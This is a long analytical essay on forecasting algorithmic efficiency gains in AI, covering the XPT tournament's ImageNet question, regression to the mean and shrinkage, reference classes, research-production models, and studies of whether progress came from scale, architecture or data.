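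Team 340's mistake does not affect the growth rates in the table above, because efficiency grows about 26-fold between 2024 and 2030 whichever starting date one uses. Those rates therefore cannot show how many participants made the same mistake. Forecasters also made mistakes about starting values on the question about hardware prices. Team 337 reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and some forecasters predicted future prices worse than those already achieved.

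The result depends more on which past period is extrapolated than on the starting date. Up to the start of April 2017, the AlexNet series doubled every 28 months, a slower pace than over the full seven years. Continuing from 44 at that pace gives about 230 for 2024 and 1,400 for 2030. The full seven-year pace gives 23,000 for 2030, roughly 16 times as much. So what the teams called "pure extrapolation" still requires a judgement about which part of the past to continue.

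Extrapolation has a respectable record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the 38 XPT questions resolved so far, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. The institute adds that many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such a rule. Training efficiency on ImageNet had been changing quickly and in jumps, so the result is weaker support for extrapolating it.

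### Reasons to doubt that the ImageNet figure would keep rising

Most of the arguments for a slowdown concern this one measure rather than AI research as a whole. Team 340 said its lowest forecasts reflected the possibility that nobody would work on the measure further. Team 341 noted that researchers had submitted nothing to OpenAI's leaderboard for new records. Teams also wrote that researchers were now interested in very large models, and that AI users might need accuracy more than efficiency.

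The empty leaderboard is good evidence that people had stopped recording progress, but not that progress had stopped. If a laboratory trains a more efficient network and nobody calculates how much compute it needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, the official factor stays at 44. Participants therefore had to forecast whether people would record efficiency gains, as well as how large those gains would be.

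Before 2019, progress on AlexNet's target continued without direct interest in it. The gains were by-products of work with other aims, such as designing networks that run on phones with little compute. The loss of interest would therefore matter only if these by-products stopped too. Team 340 thought they might, since the field had turned to extremely large models. That is plausible, because a technique that saves compute in a huge language model may not help a small image classifier.

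Team 340 also suggested that there were "hard limits" on how much computation it takes to learn to classify images well. It gave no figure, but Hernandez and Brown's data allow a rough check. AlexNet needed 2.66 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so a 23,000-fold improvement would reduce the requirement to about 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, the record holder in 2019, uses about 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOP to train on one picture once. At that rate, the network could train on about 10,000 pictures, or ten from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, seeing each picture once. It would then have to name the right category within five guesses for 79 per cent of new pictures.

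A smaller network could train on more pictures with the same compute, but even one that needed a tenth as much per picture could train on only 100,000, less than a tenth of the training set. Most of EfficientNet-b0's gain over AlexNet came from cutting the number of passes through the data from 90 to 4, which leaves few passes to cut. Even the 900-fold gain that the trend implies for 2024 would allow EfficientNet-b0 only a fifth of a single pass. The exact limit is hard to locate, but the old trend would probably have reached it well before 2030.

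This is the best argument for a low forecast on question 48, but it is weak evidence about AI in general. AlexNet's accuracy is a fixed and by now easy target. Even when researchers can no longer reduce the compute needed to reach it, they can still find large reductions on harder tasks, where networks need far more compute to begin with. Someone who gave a low answer for this reason could consistently expect fast algorithmic progress everywhere else.

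Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report on AI timelines Hadshar compares with the XPT, expected the opposite bias. She thought progress would be faster on narrow, well-defined benchmarks than towards very capable general systems, because large groups of researchers can work on a benchmark directly. Her argument suits benchmarks that people are still trying to improve on, and by 2022 training a network to AlexNet's accuracy was hardly one of them.

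### Incentives, jumps and misplaced evidence

The teams disagreed about what economic incentives would do. Team 339 reported the view that improvement stagnates once models are "good enough", because further improvement is then not worth paying for. Team 341 argued that efficiency would become more important as models grew and ran short of compute. Both can be right, because the incentives apply to different models. EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's accuracy with 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which takes a chip performing 100 trillion operations a second about one minute, so there is little reason to reduce it further. A developer whose training run occupies thousands of chips for months has a strong reason to save compute, but the savings may never show up in the AlexNet figure. So although scarce compute is a good reason to expect continued algorithmic progress, it only weakly supports a high answer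 to question 48.

Several forecasters worried that progress comes in jumps. One member of team 338 gave the team's lowest forecasts to allow for long periods without improvement. After GoogLeNet in September 2014, for example, no network in the AlexNet series set a new record for 31 months. But the average of one doubling every 16 months already includes that gap, so lowering it to allow for gaps counts them twice.

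Jumps do justify a wider range. If one large jump occurred every six years on average, at random, the chance of none between 2024 and 2030 would be about 37 per cent. A forecaster who believed this should lower the 5th and 25th percentiles a good deal, but should lower the median only if jumps are so rare that a period without one is more likely than not.

A few reasons concerned something other than training efficiency. Team 336 mentioned that quantum computing might increase computing power and speed, but faster machines do not by themselves reduce the number of operations that training requires. Team 341 thought a shift towards AI that explains its decisions might take more compute. Most systems in use could need more compute for that reason without affecting the record, which depends only on the most efficient network anyone builds.

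Team 341 also cited a public ranking in support of a high forecast. It listed several newer models that had good accuracy and needed far fewer operations than EfficientNet, which suggested that large gains might already have happened. However, the ranking counted the operations needed to process a picture, not those needed to train the network. ShuffleNet v2, for example, needed less than half as many operations per picture as EfficientNet-b0, yet it took about 1.7 times as much compute to train to AlexNet's accuracy because it required many more passes through the data. The newer models might have been more efficient to train, but confirming this would have required training them.

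### Reversion to the mean and the youth of the field

Team 337's members disagreed more than any other team's about whether very rapid improvement would continue for the next eight years. The team wrote that "a rate of 44X" is often very hard to sustain and that such levels "usually revert to the mean".

The 44-fold figure is a total over seven years, so the rate to be sustained was only 1.72-fold a year, which would multiply efficiency by about 75 from 2022 to 2030. Whether the team misunderstood the number or only expressed it loosely, the wording makes the argument sound stronger than it is.

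The team did not say which mean it expected progress to revert to, and the forecast depends on that choice. OpenAI pointed out that Moore's law would have produced an 11-fold gain over the period in which efficiency rose 44-fold. If progress fell back to the pace of Moore's law, efficiency would grow 8-fold between 2024 and 2030, the low end of the experts' range. If it fell back to doubling every five years, the slowdown Hernandez and Brown had described, efficiency would grow only 2.3-fold.

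Algorithms for solving mixed integer programs, a type of optimisation problem used in planning and scheduling, improved slightly faster than those in the AlexNet record and for three times as long. Cotra noted that the time needed to solve a standard set of these problems on unchanged hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, a gain of nearly 700,000-fold. This shows that algorithms can sustain gains of 1.7-fold a year for two decades, but one case does not show what is typical, especially since people are more likely to write about trends that lasted.

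Team 337 qualified its argument by adding that it was "relatively early days for this tech", so continued rapid improvement was plausible. Ten years had passed since AlexNet. A young field has more left to discover but may also be using up its easiest discoveries. The room left for improvement probably differs between the benchmark and the field. Ten pictures per category leave little room for further gains on AlexNet's target. For language models, by contrast, Ho and colleagues later estimated sixfold yearly gains, which are hard to reconcile with a field that had already run out of large improvements in 2022.

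## Why very high growth rates tend to fall back

The 2022 team wrote that very high rates "usually revert to the mean," which could mean three things. The seven years measured may have been lucky, so that another seven under the same conditions would show slower progress. People may have noticed the case only because its rate was so high, which would make it a poor guide to what is normal. Or progress may really slow down, for instance because the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Statisticians use "regression to the mean" for the effects of luck and selection, not for a real slowdown.

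If luck raised the measured rate, the underlying rate was lower than the measured one, and a forecaster should project slower progress even if nothing in the field is about to change. A forecaster who thinks the underlying rate was high and will fall has to explain what will reduce it and when.

### Luck and selection in the ImageNet record

*Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014), a paper on national economic growth, uses baseball to illustrate the role of luck. If a hitter's batting average over the last 20 at-bats is 50 points above normal, we would expect the average over the next 20 to be much closer to normal. We can predict this decline without any of the explanations we might invent for it afterwards.

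The growth rate measured on ImageNet could owe a lot to luck. At the end of June in each year from 2012 to 2019, the best gain over AlexNet was 1, 1, 1, 4.3, 4.3, 11, 25 and 44. Three of the seven years brought no improvement, and the other four brought factors of 4.3, 2.6, 2.3 and 1.8. If we treat the yearly changes as independent draws from one distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.25 OOM, and the standard error of their average is 0.25/√7, or about 0.094 OOM a year. The observed 44-fold gain averages 0.235 OOM a year, but the 90 per cent interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.05 to 0.42, or from one doubling every six years to one every nine months.

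Pritchett and Summers illustrate selection with the supposed curse of appearing on the cover of *Time* magazine, after which public figures often suffer a setback. Editors choose people who are doing exceptionally well, so most of them are likely to do less well afterward.

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) object that the supporting data came from a single example, linear solvers, which may not be typical.

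Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found signs of selection even within one type of problem. Satisfiability solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Their performance improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year in regular competitions, but much faster in surveys whose test problems were chosen afterwards. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective studies. The report also found that some algorithms for mixed integer programming, the optimisation problem Cotra used as an example of lasting progress, roughly doubled in speed every year. But Grace notes that the problem had drawn attention because of those gains.

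ImageNet was also a selected case, since Hernandez and Brown picked it after AlexNet had made it famous. OpenAI cautioned that it had only a few data points on a few tasks and did not know how far the trends would generalise. But ImageNet was one of the slower cases that Hernandez and Brown measured, behind translation and the two games. Selection therefore gives good reason to doubt that computing in general improves as fast as the ImageNet record, but little reason to think that the record overstates progress in AI.

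### The shrinkage formula

Statisticians correct for luck by moving an extreme measurement part of the way towards the average of similar cases, which they call shrinkage:

forecast rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × reference-class mean

w = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + error variance)

The reference class is the group of similar past cases. The variance of true rates measures how much the underlying rates in that group differ, and the error variance measures how far an observed rate typically lies from the underlying one. Both are squared standard deviations. If all members of the group improve at nearly the same underlying rate, an unusually high observation is mostly luck, so w is close to 0 and the forecast is close to the group's average. If the group is varied and the measurement is precise, w is close to 1 and the forecast is close to plain extrapolation.

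Suppose the reference class averages 0.10 OOM a year and w is 0.5. (Both numbers are only illustrations.) The forecast from the ImageNet record is then

0.5 × 0.235 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.167 OOM a year

This is growth of 47 per cent a year instead of 72 per cent. From a factor of 44 in May 2019, it leads to

44 × 10^(0.1675 × 11.58) ≈ 3,800

by the end of 2030. The unadjusted trend gives about 23,000, six times as much. So a forecaster can make a large cut to the 2030 figure without believing that anything will slow down.

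The superforecasters' median of 0.19 OOM a year fits a milder adjustment, with a w of about two-thirds if the reference-class mean is the same. They may have reached that figure another way, since many of their written reasons concerned real obstacles.

### How long high rates have lasted

Forecasters can't observe w directly, but they can estimate it by checking how well past rates predict later rates across many cases. Pritchett and Summers did this for growth in income per head in up to 142 countries. They fitted a straight line that predicted each country's growth in one decade from its growth in the decade before. The slope of that line is an estimate of w. A slope of 1 would justify extrapolating past growth in full, and a slope of 0 would mean that past growth is useless for the forecast.

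Regressions of later growth on past growth gave slopes between 0.21 and 0.38, and past growth accounted for only 6 to 13 per cent of the variation in later growth. China's income per head grew by 9.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2010. A version of the equation that also allowed for poorer countries catching up predicted that China's growth would slow to 5.0 per cent a year from 2013 to 2023 and 3.3 per cent over the next decade. Fast growth lasted better than slow growth, with an average slope of 0.44 for countries above the mean and 0.07 for those below it. With a w of 0.44 and a mean of 0.10, the ImageNet forecast for 2030 would be about 3,100.

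These slopes reflect real slowdowns as well as luck. If every country had a fixed underlying growth rate and luck did not carry over from one decade to another, growth in the 1960s would predict growth in the 1990s as well as it predicted growth in the 1970s. But the slope is 0.38 for the 1970s and only 0.15 for the 1990s. When growth in the 1970s is the predictor, the slope drops from 0.32 for the 1980s to about zero for the 2000s. Many countries' underlying rates must therefore have changed. Pritchett and Summers call the whole pattern regression to the mean. Their short answer to why rapid growth slows is "Mainly, because that is what rapid growth does," and they are more confident that it will slow than about why or when.

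Their result is a good reason not to treat a high rate as permanent, but an economy and a research field may slow down for different reasons. Professionals can also underestimate reversion. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts in 2013 had a slope of 0.48 on past growth, while the slope for actual growth over comparable periods was 0.26.

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, studied American listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year. They measured the share of surviving companies that grew faster than the median in each of five successive years. If one year's growth were unrelated to the next, that share would be 3.1 per cent, the same as the chance of five heads in five coin tosses. The actual share was 3.0 per cent for earnings, which shows no sign of persistence beyond chance, and 6.3 per cent for sales, twice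 the share expected by chance.

Past earnings growth was an equally poor guide to future earnings growth. Among companies whose earnings growth had beaten the median three years running, 12.5 per cent did so for another three years, exactly the share expected by chance. The share for sales was 22.8 per cent. Even technology companies, which many people expect to grow fast for years, had five-year runs of above-median earnings growth only 4.1 per cent of the time. These figures probably overstate persistence slightly, since companies that later disappeared had fewer runs than those that survived.

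Whether this evidence suggests that algorithmic progress will fall back depends on whether that progress behaves more like earnings or sales. Chan and colleagues attribute the earnings result to competition, which eventually removes unusual profits. Competition doesn't remove gains in algorithmic efficiency, because when rivals copy a better training method, its inventor may lose an advantage but the field keeps the gain. Sales therefore seem the better comparison, although a company can also raise its sales by cutting prices.

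The evidence closest to this subject is more favourable to extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected 66 series of technology costs, from transistors and solar panels to chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. From each past date, they projected the average rate of improvement over the previous five years up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

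Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant tendency to be too high or too low. Further ahead, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there were fewer cases to test. The errors also shrank when each forecast was based on a longer history, up to the 16 years tested in detail. If old rates had quickly gone out of date, longer histories should have made the forecasts worse. The 2022 question asked about a date eight years ahead, well within the range where extrapolation worked.

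There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 series by looking at each one's whole history, so they left out technologies whose early gains later disappeared. They also left out nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Second, the forecasts were unbiased only on average across all the technologies. They could have overestimated progress for the fastest-improving technologies and underestimated it for the slowest, with the errors cancelling out. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, so an unbiased average cannot rule it out.

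### The choice of reference class

The ImageNet rate of 1.72-fold a year is well above Moore's law, at 1.41-fold, and far above most of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's collection, where the median technology became only about 7 per cent cheaper a year. But the collection's four computer hardware series (transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes) improved by an average of 1.60-fold a year, so the ImageNet rate is only a little above average for computer hardware.

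Algorithms vary even more, though they might seem the obvious reference class. Sherry and Thompson reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods that solve the same problem. They considered only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. For example, an algorithm that needs about n × log n steps for n items improves on one that needs n².

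Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, mostly because a problem that had required an exponential number of steps became much more manageable. The median family improved by 6 per cent a year for problems with a thousand items, 15 per cent for a million and 28 per cent for a billion. The ImageNet rate of 72 per cent a year is faster than these medians, but it falls in the gap between the large cluster of families that barely improved and the large cluster above 1,000 per cent.

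Even the choice between those medians is unclear. ImageNet has 1.28 million training pictures, so the median for a million items could apply, but each picture contains thousands of pixels, and counting those would favor the median for a billion. The formula also works best when true rates roughly follow a bell curve. If a class contains one cluster of algorithms that hardly improve and another that improve enormously, few of them are near the class average, and a forecaster would do better to ask which cluster the new case resembles.

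The next table keeps w at 0.5 and changes only the reference class. The figures for technologies and hardware are averages calculated from Farmer and Lafond's results, and the figure for satisfiability solvers is the middle of Grace's range.

| Reference class | Typical factor per year | OOM per year | Forecast (OOM per year) | ImageNet factor at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solvers in competitions | 1.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1,800 |
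| 53 improving technologies | 1.11 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 1,900 |
| Median algorithm family, a million items | 1.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 2,300 |
| Median algorithm family, a billion items | 1.28 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 4,200 |
| Moore's law | 1.41 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 7,500 |
| Four hardware technologies | 1.60 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 16,000 |
| Fast mixed integer programming solvers | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 56,000 |

The forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of about 30, and the last one is higher than the 23,000 obtained by simple extrapolation. Shrinkage raises a forecast whenever the reference class has improved faster than the case being forecast.

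Reference classes can also go out of date. In 2013 Grace described progress in machine learning as steeply diminishing when measured by percentage accuracy, although it had recently sped up on some vision tasks. By 2017 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, was warning that those findings were old and that people generally thought machine learning had since progressed faster. A forecaster who used the 2013 findings as a reference class would have underestimated later progress.

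Whichever class one chooses, the uncertainty around the forecast is larger than most of these differences. Farmer and Lafond's basic model treats progress as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks that add up over time. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, m the number of years observed and τ the number of years ahead, then

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

This leaves out a correction for having to estimate K. The τ term reflects future shocks, and τ²/m reflects uncertainty about the underlying rate. For ImageNet, K is 0.25, m is 7 and τ is 11.58, so the standard deviation is about 1.4 OOM, a factor of roughly 24. The range within one standard deviation of the trend forecast of 23,000 is about 1,000 to 550,000, which includes every forecast in the table.

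### When extrapolation is the better forecast

A long record makes shrinkage less important. The transistor series covers 38 years, during which costs fell by about 39 per cent a year. With so many years, the standard error of the average rate is only about 0.017 OOM. The average rates of the 53 technologies have a standard deviation of about 0.066 OOM. Using that for the true rates, w is

0.066² / (0.066² + 0.017²) ≈ 0.94

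and the forecast is nearly the same as the trend. For the seven-year ImageNet record, with its standard error of 0.094, the same calculation gives a w of only about a third. Together with the technologies' mean of 0.047 OOM a year, that implies 0.11 OOM a year and a factor of about 800 in 2030.

I̶n practice this is probably too low.

Most of the variation among the 53 technologies comes from five very fast ones: the four hardware series and DNA sequencing. There is less reason to expect a technology that resembles those five to fall back to an average dominated by chemicals.

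Extrapolation also works when the observed rate is already close to the mean, because it then gives nearly the same forecast as assuming a return to the mean. Pritchett and Summers projected Denmark's growth rate from around the First World War, 1.9 per cent a year, forward to 2010 and came within about 1 per cent of the country's actual income per head. They attribute this apparent success to Denmark having grown at close to the normal rate all along.

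Later measurements are the best evidence against the claim that luck inflated the ImageNet rate. If it had, larger studies should on average have found lower rates, but they found higher ones, about 0.4 OOM a year for image recognition and nearly 0.5 for predicting text. Neither study exactly repeated the original measurement, since Erdil and Besiroglu's image study covered all levels of accuracy and the text study concerned a different task. But both suggest that 0.235 OOM a year was not unusually fast for AI.

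The case for shrinkage is much stronger for the highest of the newer estimates, Scher's weighted average of 57-fold a year. The trend lines behind it are so scattered that w, the weight on this estimate, should be low, and a forecaster should move it a long way towards the other estimates. Scher's own overall estimate is much lower than 57-fold.

Using other AI tasks as the reference class, with a mean of 0.4 OOM a year and w still at 0.5, raises the ImageNet forecast for 2030 to about 200,000. That is almost certainly impossible, because it would leave only enough compute to train EfficientNet-b0 on about one image per category. The formula uses only past rates, so it cannot account for a limit that progress has not yet reached.

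## What drives algorithmic progress and what would slow it

Most explanations of what drives algorithmic progress borrow a model from the economics of innovation. In that model, research by people and computers raises efficiency, and each further improvement takes more research than the last.

### The research production model

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and Whitfill and colleagues both start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones. In its simplest form it is

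dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research input and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers can remove duplicated text from a model's training data only once, for example, and after that they have to look for something more difficult.

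Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

More research raises g, and higher efficiency lowers it. The growth rate is steady when the two effects cancel, which happens when R^λ grows as fast as A^β. If research input grows at rate n, this means

λ × n = β × g, so g = (λ/β) × n = r × n

The ratio r measures the returns to research. In the long run, efficiency grows r times as fast as research input. A laboratory that kept its staff and computers constant would still make discoveries, but its efficiency growth would slow towards zero.

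*Efficiency vs Capability* puts the growth of research staff at 0.86 a year and the growth of efficiency at 0.92. These are natural logarithms, so staff grew about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold. Then

r = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

and each doubling of the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^1.07, or 2.1. Now suppose research input grows by only 10 per cent a year, which is 0.095 in logarithms. Long-run growth in efficiency is 1.07 × 0.095 ≈ 0.10, or 1.1-fold a year. Efficiency used to double every nine months, and it would now take almost seven years.

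The equation also shows how fast the decline would come. If g₀ is the growth rate before the slowdown and g∞ the new long-run rate, then after t years

1/g = 1/g∞ + (1/g₀ − 1/g∞) × e^(−λnt)

The speed depends on both the ratio r and λ. The table assumes that input growth drops immediately to 10 per cent.

| Years after the slowdown | Efficiency growth per year, λ = 1 | Efficiency growth per year, λ = 0.5 |
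|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 1 | 1.7× | 2.0× |
| 2 | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| 5 | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| 10 | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| Long run | 1.1× | 1.1× |

The logarithmic growth rate halves in about 17 months if λ is 1 and in just under three years if λ is 0.5. The rest of the decline takes decades. Whitfill and colleagues say that progress adjusts with a half-life of months, but they are describing inputs that grow as quickly as computing power does now. The adjustment takes much longer when inputs grow slowly.

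### Why r is poorly known

The figure of 1.07 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. *Efficiency vs Capability* also lists earlier estimates for several fields. The last column of this table shows the long-run growth each estimate would allow if research input grew by 10 per cent a year.

| Field | r | Range | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.05–1.11× |
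| AI models, the estimate above | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.04–1.27× |
| Computer vision, lower estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.04–1.41× |
| Computer vision, higher estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.07–1.22× |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.11–1.36× |

Even the top of the widest range gives progress of only 1.41-fold a year, the pace of Moore's law. So forecasters who accept the model can agree that a sharp drop in input growth would end the rapid progress of recent years, even if they use different values of r.

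Part of the uncertainty in r comes from the rate of progress. The 0.92 combines four estimates, including 1.17 from the price of using models, 0.99 from text prediction and 0.09 from the small part of the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that does not depend on the scale of computing. The data also cover different periods, with the staff figures starting in late 2022 and the price data in April 2024. If progress were 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, r would be about 2.7.

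Research input is no easier to measure. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use growth rates of about 1.3 a year for research computing, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency. If staff are the only input counted, r is 1.1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.3. If computing has a weight of two-thirds and staff one-third, combined input grows by about 1.15 a year and r is just under 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise.

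More years of similar data might not help much, because staff, experimental compute and training compute have all grown quickly alongside efficiency, making it hard to tell which of them caused the progress. If growth in training compute caused some of the measured gains, these estimates of r overstate research's contribution.

### Experiments on where the gains came from

If efficiency had risen 10-fold a year, it would have grown about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho points out in Epoch AI's review that the two models' designs are too similar to make this easy to believe. The 2024 study of text prediction raises a similar puzzle, because its rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

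In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT looked for the inventions behind that gain. The figures here are from the paper's 2026 revision unless otherwise stated.

They began with ablation experiments, in which a researcher replaces one part of a system and measures the difference. The test system was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reduce its text-prediction error to a fixed level.

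| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling internal signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A different schedule for the size of adjustments | Under 1.05× |

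The combined gains were even smaller. Reverting four parts of the Transformer to older versions raised the compute requirement only 1.33-fold, although their separate effects implied a 3.55-fold increase. Reverting one part at a time makes each part look more important because the rest of the system was designed to work with the newer version. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in the Model T.

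To test whether the gains depend on scale, they then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. The LSTM is an older design that processes text one word at a time. For each design, the error above an estimated minimum fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the version with older parts and 0.067 for the LSTM.

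The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because its exponent is larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. In these fits, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The two Transformers had almost the same exponent, so the changes since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

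Another gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. Under a rule published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times, and tested this finding with a model called Chinchilla. The difference between the two approaches is small for modest models and grows for very large ones.

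Extending these curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the MIT researchers divided up the progress since the LSTM as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers under Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
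| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The "everything else" row includes an assumed 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold progress a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the study of text prediction. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

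The total may count the Chinchilla gain twice. The fitted curves show a roughly 400-fold efficiency gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer at 2023 levels of compute, but the Transformers in that comparison already split their compute efficiently between model size and training data. Multiplying 400 by 3.7 for Chinchilla and by 2 for mixture-of-experts models gives about 3,000, close to the published total. Leaving out the 3.7 would reduce the published total to about 900, or 1.9-fold a year.

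### What happens if compute stops growing

If most gains depend on scale, efficiency can appear to rise without any new ideas. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. The model's efficiency relative to the LSTM would rise by about 63 per cent a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2-fold. Growth relative to the LSTM would stop if the developer stopped increasing compute.

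*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the size of this effect using figures from the first version of the MIT paper. With compute growing as it actually did, the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it was 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Even the smaller gain depends heavily on the switch to Transformers, and nobody knows when another invention of that size will come.

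Limits on compute could also delay discovery. A method that helps only large models looks unimpressive in a small experiment, so a lab without the compute for a larger one may discard it. Epoch AI's review also cites an OpenAI researcher who said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. In the production model, both problems make it hard to replace experimental compute with more staff.

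The extrapolation is the weakest part of the MIT study. Ho objects that it extends results from runs of at most 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP to models about 100,000 times larger. In the revised paper, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent, while keeping the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The researchers reply that their Transformer exponent agrees with another careful study, which found 0.092 to 0.106, but the Chinchilla study found 0.154 using different data.

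The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. The paper acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponent.

Forethought thinks the study may instead understate the importance of scale, because it treats the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant 2-fold. Estimates from other experiments include 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The size of the gain differs between these experiments, but it grows with compute in each of them.

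### Better data as a rival explanation

The MIT experiments used the same web text throughout, so they could not measure gains from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data produced most of the measured progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. But Millidge sees signs that algorithms began to contribute more in 2025, as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) started to work well and laboratories adopted larger changes to model design.

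In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured how much better data and better training recipes had each improved efficiency. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold.

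The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold (12 × 3.7), so they overlap substantially. The combined rate is well below the 2024 estimate of about 3-fold a year for pretraining. Patel and Han suggest that their small experiment missed improvements that matter mainly in large models, such as changes that keep long training runs from failing.

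Applying the 12-to-3.7 ratio to the best current systems is risky, because the benefit of filtering may shrink with scale while the benefit of the Transformer grows. A small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from a huge collection of uneven quality. Filtering too strictly also leaves less text, and repeating that text many times works less well than using fresh text of lower average quality.

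The difference between these explanations matters most when forecasting progress after compute growth slows. If progress depends on scale, it should slow soon afterwards. If it comes from better data, developers could keep improving models with the same amount of compute, at least for a while. Ho thinks both contribute, and notes that models improved in the year before the review even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

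A dependence on scale also doesn't necessarily mean that future progress will be slower. Forethought argues that larger training runs may allow new kinds of improvement, in which case past progress at fixed compute is a poor guide to what researchers will find with more compute. That is possible, but nobody has evidence yet of how much improvement larger runs would allow.

### How long research inputs can keep growing

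In May 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, published an estimate that combines progress so far with a slowdown in inputs. Lifland put software progress at about 6.3-fold a year and growth in training compute at 4.5-fold. Software therefore accounted for 55 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

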